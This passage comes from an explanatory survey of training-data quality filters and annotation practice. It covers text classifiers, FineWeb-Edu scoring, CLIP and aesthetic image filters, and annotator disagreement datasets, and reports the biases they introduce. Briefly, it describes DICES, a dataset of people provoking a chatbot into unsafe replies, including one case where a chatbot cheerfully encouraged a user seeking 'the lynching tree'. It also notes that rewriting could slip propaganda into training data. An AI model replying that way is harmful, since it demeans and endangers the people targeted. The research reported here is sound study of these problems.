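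They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate products' quality scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than a collection of self-published novels.

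These results mean that a reviewer can't treat a high score from the filter as evidence that a page is true or well written. They don't show that the filter failed at its task, because OpenAI did not build it to check facts or judge poetry.

### Whose websites the filters remove

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues examined a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe* (2024). They collected 10.3 million websites that had a page where the owners describe themselves, and automatically extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five compared text with a reference collection, four identified English, and one applied rules about features such as length and repetition.

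To compare the filters that give scores, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and, in a separate test, kept only the highest-scoring 10%. If occupation made no difference, every rate below would be about 10%. The table shows the results for the filter modelled on GPT-3's:

| Lost most pages in the first test | Removed | Kept most pages in the second test | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
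| Home inspectors | 33% | Correspondents | 38% |
| Realtors | 24% | Game developers | 37% |
| Real estate agents | 23% | Game designers | 36% |
| Inspectors | 23% | Essayists | 34% |

The choice of reference texts affected these lists. When Wikipedia was the only reference, the people who kept the most pages included sopranos, conductors and composers, while those who lost the most included wedding planners, dental assistants and women who called themselves "momma". Two filters that both used Wikipedia but relied on different methods, a classifier and a measure of perplexity, ranked topics quite differently, with a correlation of 0.38.

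The filters generally favoured pages by individuals over those by organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower for quality, but a country's economic output was not significantly linked to its scores. Topic generally influenced the quality classifiers more than location or whether the owner was an individual. Together with the school newspaper results, this suggests that much of the social bias arises indirectly, because different people write about different subjects.

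Location mattered more for the programs that identify English, which gave low scores to sites from Asia even when the researchers compared sites on the same topics. Some of the low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained foreign names that the programs mistook for another language.

The study tested filters one at a time, whereas developers usually apply several in sequence. It also left out race and gender, which people seldom state on such pages, so it could not test for the gap between men and women that Stranisci and Hardmeier found. Some website owners would rather not have their work used for training, so removal is not always a loss to the writer.

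### Scoring text for educational value

Some developers now use a written definition of quality instead of a reference collection. A widely copied example comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes how researchers selected educational pages from a large English web collection:

1. They asked Meta's model Llama 3 to score a sample of pages. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic and a second if it addresses education more directly, even if it is superficial or disorganised. It earns a third if it introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fourth is for clear, highly relevant material at a level no higher than grade school, and the fifth for outstanding teaching material.
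2. They trained a small classifier to predict these scores, because running the large model on every page would cost too much.
3. The classifier scored the whole collection, and they kept the pages with a score of at least 3.

The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

Written criteria are easier to examine than a classifier trained on several collections. Readers can see from these criteria that an excellent report on a village football match would probably earn no more than a point or two, and that a postgraduate textbook, however good, could not earn the fourth point if Llama 3 followed the instructions strictly. But they can't tell from the criteria how consistently the model applies them, or what else the small classifier learns from its scores.

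### Rewriting pages in encyclopedia style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (May 2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether presentation alone could change the scores. They had an AI model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The mean score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Mean scores from two similar classifiers distributed by Nvidia rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59.

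Most pages still scored below the threshold of 3. About 6% of the rewritten pages passed the FineWeb-Edu filter after originally scoring 2 or less (the paper's abstract puts the share at 7%). Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

Some of this increase may be justified. Under the criteria, clear writing raises a page's score and advertising counts as irrelevant, so a page could become more suitable for teaching when an AI model tidies it up. The model may also have added or lost information despite its instructions. Still, the result suggests that a writer who knows the conventions of an encyclopedia has an advantage over one who presents the same facts differently. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could exploit this to get propaganda into training data.

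The researchers also checked the AI labels from which such classifiers learn. Three master's students scored each of 100 pages using the same criteria as Llama 3.1, and their scores were on average 0.77 points lower. The researchers had chosen pages whose classifier scores changed the most after rewriting and spread them evenly across the AI model's scores, so the gap on ordinary pages could be quite different.

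An average gap can't show whether the AI scores are biased against particular writers. If the model scored every page 0.77 points too high, developers could raise the threshold by the same amount, and the same pages would pass as if people had scored them. Bias would arise if the model inflated scores more for some styles or subjects than for others. To measure that, people would need to score enough pages of each kind.

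### Better results on benchmarks

The main defence of quality filters is that they produce more capable models. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu's makers trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters (adjustable values) on up to 350 billion tokens. It did better than models trained on unfiltered text on several benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC (school science questions). *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) notes that text selected in this way can match the results of unfiltered text with as little as a tenth of the tokens. Since training costs rise with the number of tokens, developers have a strong reason to filter.

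Filtering can be too strict. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compares 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on equal-sized datasets, which a GPT-3-style filter had selected with varying strictness. Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering made the models worse at downstream tasks.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. A filter that selects school material should help most with questions like those in school exams. Some developers deliberately select text that resembles the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a classifier trained to find web pages similar to benchmark questions. By default, the method kept the top 10% of tokens. This is a reasonable way to prepare a model for those tasks, but a better exam result is weak evidence that the model has learned to understand a dialect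 or answer a question about wedding planning.

### Removing bad text

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, investigated why the filters work. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered using several reference collections. As they kept a smaller share of the web text, the models generally became more accurate on the easier ARC questions but often became worse at predicting text from the reference collection itself. With strict filtering, some predicted that text less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. If the filter had simply found more text like the reference collection, these predictions should have improved.

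The explanation lies in what the classifier learns. If it works perfectly and trains on equal amounts of both kinds of text, its score for a document is:

score = r / (r + w)

Here *r* is how common such documents are in the reference collection and *w* is how common they are on the web. A document can score highly because it is typical of the reference collection or because it is unusual on the web. The table uses invented shares for four types of text and adds the chance of surviving GPT-3's keep rule:

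| Type of text | Share of reference collection | Share of web | Score | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 30% | 5% | 0.86 | 30% |
| Technical manuals | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.91 | 46% |
| Advertising | 1% | 30% | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| Dialect writing | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.3% |

The manuals score higher than the news, although they are a tiny part of the reference collection. Advertising scores low because it is so common on the web. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filters improve models more by removing bad text, such as advertising, than by recognising good text. But the classifier can't distinguish text that people left out of the reference collection because it was bad from text that they overlooked. In this example it treats dialect writing almost exactly like advertising.

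In another experiment, the researchers selected the top 20% of a web collection and used it as a new reference collection, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of test questions correctly. They then used the same reference collection to train a second filter and kept the top 1% of the web text. A model trained on this text answered 53.8% correctly. This suggests that a filter can produce better training data than its own reference collection. However, the reference collection was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment does not show that filtered web pages are better than a large collection chosen by people.

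Nait Saada and colleagues also questioned whether the scores measure quality in any general sense. They reasoned that if one dataset is better than another, a model trained on it should do well even when tested on the worse one. This was mostly true when they made text worse by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked text with a quality classifier. They concluded that the classifier's scores come closer to measuring similarity in style or subject.

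They recommend using filters to remove bad data at scale instead of searching for a tiny set of excellent documents. A more lenient threshold would also keep more unusual writing. In most of their tests, though, accuracy on the science questions continued to rise as the filter became stricter.

### English criteria in other languages

Many developers have reused FineWeb-Edu's criteria for other languages, often with few changes. The Hindi version in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) still refers to school curricula and grade school. The Portuguese version in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) also gives the lowest score to text that is very short, very simple or badly formatted. *Repetition over Diversity* used an AI model to score 500,000 German pages with the original criteria and added separate scores for coherence and information value.

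Simple rules designed for English can also fail on Arabic text. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, describe a rule from C4 that removes pages with fewer than three paragraphs of at least 200 characters. They show a good Arabic article that the rule would remove because only one of its paragraphs is long enough. To choose cut-offs for their own rules, they sorted pages into ten groups by each measure, such as the share of unique words, and read 100 random pages from each group to see what a rule would discard.

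Abbas and colleagues also adapted the educational criteria to Arabic. An AI model scored a million Arabic pages, and a small classifier learned to predict the scores with an accuracy of about 70%, similar to the English version. The team removed only pages that scored 0 or 1, about 20% of the data, whereas FineWeb-Edu, with its threshold of 3, removed about 91% of the English collection. Inspection of the low-scoring Arabic pages revealed advertisements and adult content that earlier filters had missed.

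Another of their filters poses a greater risk to dialects. It removed the 5% of text with the highest perplexity according to a model of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in education and the media. Nobody speaks this variety as a first language, and the regional dialects differ from it in vocabulary and grammar. Dialect text is likely to be harder for the model to predict, so the filter could remove good dialect writing along with meaningless text.

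Similar criteria can also select different subjects in different languages. For their Romanian dataset, Negoiță and colleagues used 100 scored texts to choose an AI annotator. People had scored only 50, and the others were translated English pages that kept their scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The chosen model labelled over a million Romanian pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels filtered the rest. A model trained on the filtered text did better on Romanian translations of MMLU, ARC and a third benchmark.

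Food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English collections before filtering. Filtering increased that share in Romanian and reduced it in English, and the filtered Romanian text contained less science and mathematics. The researchers used different programs to identify topics in the two languages, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer can't assume that a filter tested in English will favour the same subjects in other languages.

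In October 2026, Sabolčec and colleagues extended English classifiers to more than 100 languages. An AI model translated about five million pages into English, and the existing classifiers scored the translations. The researchers then trained a new classifier to predict these scores from the original pages, and used it to keep the top 10% of pages in each language. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on English and 20 other languages, the average benchmark score rose from 38.5% with unfiltered text to 41.4% with the filtered version based on FineWeb-Edu.

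They also looked for losses in regional knowledge. On INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional questions in many languages, the same small model scored 29.1% with filtered text and 28.2% without, so there was no sign of a loss. On CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of different cultures, they compared models with eight billion parameters:

| Filter used in the last stage of training | CulturalBench score |
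|---|---|
| New classifier trained on many languages | 61.6% |
| Strongest existing multilingual filter | 61.4% |
| New classifier trained only on English | 59.3% |

The result suggests that a classifier should be trained on pages in many languages, even if the criteria come from English. But all three models used filtered text, so the comparison can't show how much cultural knowledge filtering removes. The filtered text also made up less than 1% of their training data, because the last stage added only 63 billion tokens to the earlier 9.5 trillion. Sabolčec and colleagues add the condition that the original English classifier must be unbiased. They regard the educational criteria as culturally neutral, although countries differ in what they teach at school.

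The new classifier gave lower scores to languages missing from its training data, so selecting the top 10% separately for each language kept more pages in those languages than a single threshold would have. The method does not protect dialects that a program has grouped with a larger language. A Bavarian match report labelled as German would have to score in the top 10% of all German pages, including those from textbooks and encyclopedias in Standard German.

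## Filters for image and caption data, from 2021

Quality filters for text keep pages that resemble good examples or meet written criteria. For image collections, developers usually check whether each picture matches its caption. They do this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on about 400 million images with English captions. According to *Data Filtering Networks* (2023), most large public collections of captioned images depend on this model.

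The captions come from alt text, a description that a web page's author can attach to an image for people who use screen readers. If a football club posts a photograph of a penalty save, the alt text might describe the save, repeat a file name or list search keywords. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, which found that 22.1% of the images had no alt text and that 10.9% of those with alt text had an uninformative word such as "blank".

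### How CLIP filtering works

The filter has four steps:

1. CLIP converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. CLIP converts the caption into a second embedding of the same length.
3. A program calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, *u* and *v*.
4. The program keeps the pair if the similarity is above a cut-off, and otherwise discards it.

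The formula for step 3 is:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is higher when the two lists point in a similar direction. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the penalty photograph's were (0.6, 0.8). A caption describing the save might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), giving a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A file name with the embedding (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. All three lists have a vector length of 1, so the division changes nothing. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, and real scores are much lower.

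The best-known users of this method are LAION, a non-profit organisation that a German schoolteacher founded in 2021, and DataComp, a competition to build better image datasets. They used these cut-offs:

| Dataset | Cut-off | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.30 | 413 million |
| LAION-5B, English captions | 0.28 | 2.32 billion |
| LAION-5B, other captions | 0.26 | 3.53 billion |
| DataComp, top 30% | 0.243 | 3.8 billion |

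DataComp used a larger version of CLIP than LAION did for English, so its lower cutoff doesn't mean its filter was more lenient. With LAION's version, the cutoff for the top 30% of DataComp's pairs would be 0.281.

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) say in *LAION-400M* that they chose a filter cutoff of 0.3 after people inspected examples. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that the filter removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates, and they call human control "intractable" at that scale. At five seconds per pair, 10,000 full-time reviewers would need about three and a half years to check all 50 billion. Even for the 24 million samples in *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) had people review only the conversion plan for each source and a random sample of the output.

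Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) chose the cut-off for *DataComp* by comparing models trained on differently filtered data. They collected 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, filtered them in different ways and trained the same kind of model on each version. A model trained on all the pairs classified 72.3% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, and one trained on the top 30% by CLIP score classified 76.4% correctly. Random selections of the same size did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs. A model trained on the final dataset, DataComp-1B, whose pictures also had to resemble ImageNet's, reached 79.2%. The ImageNet test favours a dataset selected this way. Across all 38 tests, the average score was 4.2 percentage points higher than with unfiltered data, compared with 6.9 on ImageNet alone.

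None of these results shows which people and places the filter removes. CLIP scores an image-caption pair partly by how well it fits the associations in CLIP's own training data, which OpenAI has not published. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset takes on CLIP's flaws and biases.

### Who the filter excludes

Hong and colleagues could measure the exclusions because DataComp's organisers had published the unfiltered pairs as well as the filtered ones. They applied the top-30% cut-off to 12.8 million of the unfiltered pairs and compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

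The data did not record who was in the pictures, so the researchers inferred it in several ways. They searched captions for the same identity words that Dodge and colleagues had used for C4. They ran Amazon's face-analysis program on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. They also used CLIP embeddings to compare those faces with portraits of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. They inferred region from the caption's language, the website's country domain and the server's location.

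Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed CLIP filtering much less often than captions with other identity words. The word list used to filter C4 had a similar effect on text, but it targeted sexual words, whereas CLIP filtering only compares captions with pictures.

Results for pictures of women were less consistent. Captions that mentioned "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. But among pictures with a single face, those that Amazon's program labelled female had a pass rate 3.8 percentage points lower than those it labelled male. These results are compatible because a caption that contains "woman" is in English and probably describes the picture, which raises its score, while a photograph of a woman may have a product code for a caption.

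Among faces that the program classified as under 20, female faces passed more often than male ones. Above that age, male faces passed more often, and older women had especially low pass rates.

Most of the country domains with the lowest pass rates were non-Western. Among English captions alone, some non-Western countries had high pass rates and the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller, so language explains part of the regional difference.

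### How the filter widened existing gaps

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a group that is already scarce in the raw data also passes less often. The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the two pass rates:

ratio after filtering = ratio before × (larger group's pass rate / smaller group's pass rate)

In the comparison with the 597 portraits, 27.6% of male faces and 24.9% of female faces passed. That difference of less than 3 percentage points raises the number of male faces per female face by about 11%. The table shows this result, the one from Amazon's program and an estimate for English:

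| | Before filter | After filter |
|---|---|---|
| Male faces per 100 female faces, Amazon's program | 142 | 164 |
| Male faces per 100 female faces, portrait comparison | 126 | 139 |
| Share of captions in English | 35.5% | About 57% |

The last figure follows from pass rates of 48% for English and 30% overall. According to Amazon's labels, the female share of faces fell from 41% to 38%, a smaller change than the growth of the male lead from 42% to 64% might suggest.

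The results for race do not fit the pattern. Faces that the portrait comparison classified as White made up 66.8% of the raw data, but they passed less often than those classified as Black or Latino. Only faces classified as Asian had a lower pass rate. The portrait comparison was also unreliable for some groups. In a test on portraits whose subjects had stated their race, it correctly classified only 65% of Latina women.

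Differences between websites may explain some of the gaps. Stock-photo sites, which need accurate descriptions so that customers can find pictures, had by far the highest pass rate of any website category. If a group appears more often on sites with careful captions, pictures of that group will pass more often even if CLIP treats every group alike. Researchers could test for bias in CLIP by scoring the same picture with captions that differ only in the identity word. Hong and colleagues measured what the filter did to this collection and left tests of the causes to later work.

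The language result also applies less directly to the finished datasets. Another DataComp-1B filter accepts only English, so it excludes captions in other languages whatever their CLIP score. LAION scored captions in other languages with a multilingual version of CLIP and used a lower cut-off, so its gap may be smaller.

### What the sexual-content filter missed

Before applying CLIP, Gadre and colleagues used a text classifier and an image classifier to find sexual and other unsuitable content, and removed about 19% of the pairs they had downloaded. LAION instead tagged about 3% of the images in LAION-5B as sexual and let users decide whether to remove them.

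Hong and colleagues checked 400,000 image-caption pairs that had passed DataComp's classifiers. Of these, 4,104 came from websites that an internet company had categorised as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsuitable for work. The researchers read those captions, without viewing the pictures, and judged 211 sexually explicit. At that rate, the full pool would contain nearly 7 million such captions. The true number is probably higher, because they read only English captions from sites the company had categorised this way.

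The CLIP filter removed 200 of the 211, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. The remaining 11 would correspond to about 350,000 in the full pool, but this estimate is rough because it depends on so few cases.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. LAION (2024) later removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse material and concluded that filters alone could not reliably exclude such material.

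LAION's collections are still in use. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes them as the most common source for open versions of CLIP. The dataset in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) is a subset of the cleaned version.

### The people behind the LAION-Aesthetics scores

A matching caption doesn't make a picture attractive, so developers of image generators often add a filter for appearance. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor takes an image's CLIP embedding and estimates how much people would like the picture on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on them. The predictor's preferences came from three sets of ratings, which Taylor, Agnew and colleagues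 (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced through code, documentation and a video that did not appear in search results:

| Source | Images | Median ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 201 | Users of a photography contest website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | 18 LAION volunteers |

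The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87.4% of the ratings in SAC. SAC and LAION-Logos together supplied only about 0.4% of all the ratings but 40% of the images, and the predictor learned from one average score per image, so the enthusiasts' influence was much greater than their share of the ratings. If their ratings were spread evenly over SAC's images, they and the 18 volunteers, fewer than 70 people in all, determined the scores of more than a third of the training images.

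Most of these images had only one rating, so nobody could measure how well raters agreed on them, and the predictor could learn any taste the raters shared. According to SAC's documentation, the raters were mostly Western technology enthusiasts whose preferences would lean towards science and fantasy.

Contest voters judged how good a photograph was for a set topic, while the other raters judged each picture on its own. Photographs in contests on unpleasant topics such as fear tended to receive lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to score pictures lower for an unpleasant mood. AVA's makers also found that photographs on which voters disagreed tended to be unconventional, but the predictor's training used only the average score, which doesn't show how much voters disagreed.

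Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone. He said in the video that he chose the model by looking at its results and combined the datasets according to his "subjective taste". He invited others to improve the predictor, but LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

### How the predictor scored museum art

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a cut-off that researchers often use for high-quality images. Of these, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55. The table uses a lower cut-off of 6, which more images reached:

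| Department | Images | Median score | Scored at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art. However, European sculpture scored about as low as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scored lower still. Much of the gap between departments may therefore arise because the predictor scores flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, as the researchers also suggest. Comparing only paintings from different cultures would help separate the two explanations. Whatever the cause, a cut-off of 6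 would remove every image from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

A second test used 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic French street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 pictures did, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Taylor and colleagues argue that the score measures photorealism more than general quality. The contest photographs, which made up 60% of the training images, may explain why photorealistic images score higher.

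### Captions that mention women, men and LGBTQ+ people

The researchers also compared the captions of about 625,000 LAION-Aesthetics images that scored at least 6.5 with the captions in the full collection of 1.2 billion images. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), as Dodge and colleagues had for C4, but here a positive value means that images whose captions contain a word are more likely than average to be kept. Captions that mentioned women had the highest PMI of any group tested. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be filtered out.

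Some of these comparisons are based on very few images. Among the images with high scores, 15,706 had captions that mentioned "woman" or "women", 102 mentioned "gay", 20 "lesbian", 9 "transgender" and 2 "bisexual". None mentioned "non-binary". The counts are exact for this dataset, but with only 9 "transgender" captions, chance alone could make the predictor look about twice as harsh or half as harsh on such pictures as it usually is. Even so, a developer who trains on this selection gets almost no pictures labelled as showing transgender people.

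Captions also leave majority identities unstated. Images whose captions mentioned African or Asian people were more likely to score highly than those whose captions mentioned Caucasian or European people. This does not show that the predictor gives higher scores to pictures of African or Asian people, because a caption for a picture of a white couple will usually just mention a couple. The few captions that do contain "Caucasian" may come from unusual sources, and their images may not be typical of pictures of white people. Hong and colleagues dropped the word "white" from their own analysis after finding that it usually described clothes.

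For the same reason, pictures of heterosexual people are hard to find by searching captions. To learn how a filter affects these pictures, reviewers need to look at them or ask the people shown.

Even a reliable difference in pass rates does not show which group is better off. People use image generators to make sexual pictures of women without their consent, and Taylor and colleagues expect that selecting more images of women for training could make this worse. They did not test this, and it is a separate question whether models trained on less filtered image data behave differently.

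Many of the high-scoring images came from websites such as DeviantArt and Redbubble, where independent artists share or sell their work. A high score made it more likely that developers would train on that work, usually without permission, to build programs that compete with those artists.

Taylor and colleagues therefore want developers to describe what a score measures, such as photorealism, and to say which styles they have chosen to favour, instead of recommending a better universal measure of beauty. AVA's makers had already allowed for such distinctions in 2012, when they grouped some of the contests into 14 photographic styles, including long exposure and motion blur.

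## Annotator disagreement and who the annotators are, from 2021

When a dataset reports only an average score or a majority label, its users can't see whether annotators disagreed or who was outvoted. Methods such as Dawid-Skene assume that each item has one true label and treat answers that differ from it as errors. Since about 2021, more researchers have treated disagreement as information, because people can read the same sentence carefully and still differ about whether it is hateful. These researchers keep every annotator's answer, often with the person's age, gender or ethnicity.

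*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) also describes a technical problem with majority voting. Different annotators usually label different sentences, so if most of one group find a phrase offensive and most of another do not, majority votes give the same phrase opposite labels. A model then learns from contradictory examples even though each annotator was consistent.

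### Seven votes against three

Suppose ten annotators judge a sentence about an ethnic group. Seven call it harmless and three call it harmful, and those three are the panel's only members of the group. If membership made no difference, the three "harmful" votes would come from exactly these people 1 time in 120. But a dataset with 12,000 sentences that split seven to three would contain about 100 such coincidences, so researchers need to see the pattern repeat.

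The table shows what four methods make of the sentence, assuming that the models predict each person's vote correctly:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Harmless |
| Label distribution | 70% harmless, 30% harmful |
| One output per annotator | Seven "harmless" and three "harmful", each linked to a person |
| Jury, 3 of 12 seats for the targeted group | Harmless, 9 to 3 |
| Jury, 7 of 12 seats for the targeted group | Harmful, 7 to 5 |

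The majority label discards the objection. The distribution of labels shows that three people objected, but not whether they belong to the group. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that someone making a decision usually needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people disagree.

### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a model with a shared part that processes the text and a small separate output for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. The majority vote of the outputs matched the annotators' majority label with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the majority-label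 model.

A final vote among the outputs still overrules the three people in the example, but developers can see the split first. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measure the split by multiplying the shares on each side, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here, close to the maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, the product averaged 0.17 when the model's prediction was wrong and 0.05 when it was right, so a platform could send posts with high values to a human moderator.

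The method needs many labels from each person. On Reddit posts labelled for six emotions, it did better than the ordinary model on two emotions and worse on four. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four emotions, although most of the differences were small. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group. This also takes less computation than modelling every person separately.

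### Choosing a jury

Jury learning also predicts each annotator's answer, but a developer first sets the makeup of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as gender, ethnicity or politics. The program draws matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages. The makeup can change with the subject, for example to include more women when a comment is about women.

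Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. They compared how far three models were from each person's actual rating:

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Text and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

The text-only model had its largest error for Black annotators (1.12, compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators). The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

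The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 usable designs, the share of jurors who were not white was 2.9 times the share of annotators who were not white in the original dataset, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's composition affects outcomes, but not that the new outcomes were better, because nobody had an independent set of correct answers.

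### DICES

Most datasets have three to five labels per item, too few to compare groups of annotators on a single item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more for *DICES Dataset*. Raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. The other part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

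In one of the 350 conversations, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully encouraged them. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called the conversation unsafe. At those rates, a majority of five randomly chosen Black raters would call it unsafe 84% of the time, and a majority of five randomly chosen white raters 25% of the time. An ordinary dataset would contain only one panel's verdict, with no sign that another panel would probably have reached the opposite one.

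Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration. Across all the conversations, race alone had little clear effect once they accounted for other characteristics, but some combinations of race and gender mattered more. They estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white men or white women. The estimate for East Asian women depends on few people, because the sample had only 24 East Asian raters.

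Quality checks can remove unusual opinions. Homan and colleagues used frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign of carelessness, although they inspected each case before removing anyone. In the 350-conversation part, the checks removed 6 of 29 Black raters and 5 of 30 white raters, so the removal rate was not much higher for Black raters.

### Who agrees with existing labels

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined whose opinions existing datasets match. They collected 16,299 new labels for 600 items from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries, who took part to see how their answers compared with other people's. Half the items came from a dataset about acceptable behaviour. Its original labels correlated at 0.76 with the average answers of people from English-speaking countries, but at only 0.45 with those of people from Latin America.

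Part of that gap comes from the number of volunteers. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 labels per item and Latin America fewer than one. An average of many labels contains less random error, which raises its correlation with other measurements. If *r* is the reliability of one label, the reliability of an average of *k* labels is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The observed correlation is proportional to the square root of this figure. If *r* is 0.5, Latin Americans who held the same views as the English-speaking group would still have scored only about 0.55. The same calculation predicts 0.73 for people whose first language isn't English, who gave about seven labels per item. They scored 0.62, so the number of labels does not fully explain their lower agreement. Volunteers from the region that the study calls "Confucian" scored 0.75, so the pattern is also not simply a split between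 Western and non-Western countries.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected preferences between chatbots instead of labels for existing text. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies, with no guidelines on what a good reply was. The ranking of models depended on who took part. Mistral-7B, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

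Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the US population as a whole better than models chosen by representative panels of 100, but suited people who were not white less well. The study's participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### Where demographics explain little

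If annotators' backgrounds strongly shaped their answers, a model given that information should predict the answers better. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training a language model to predict individual answers about matters such as offensiveness and politeness. They used five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people.

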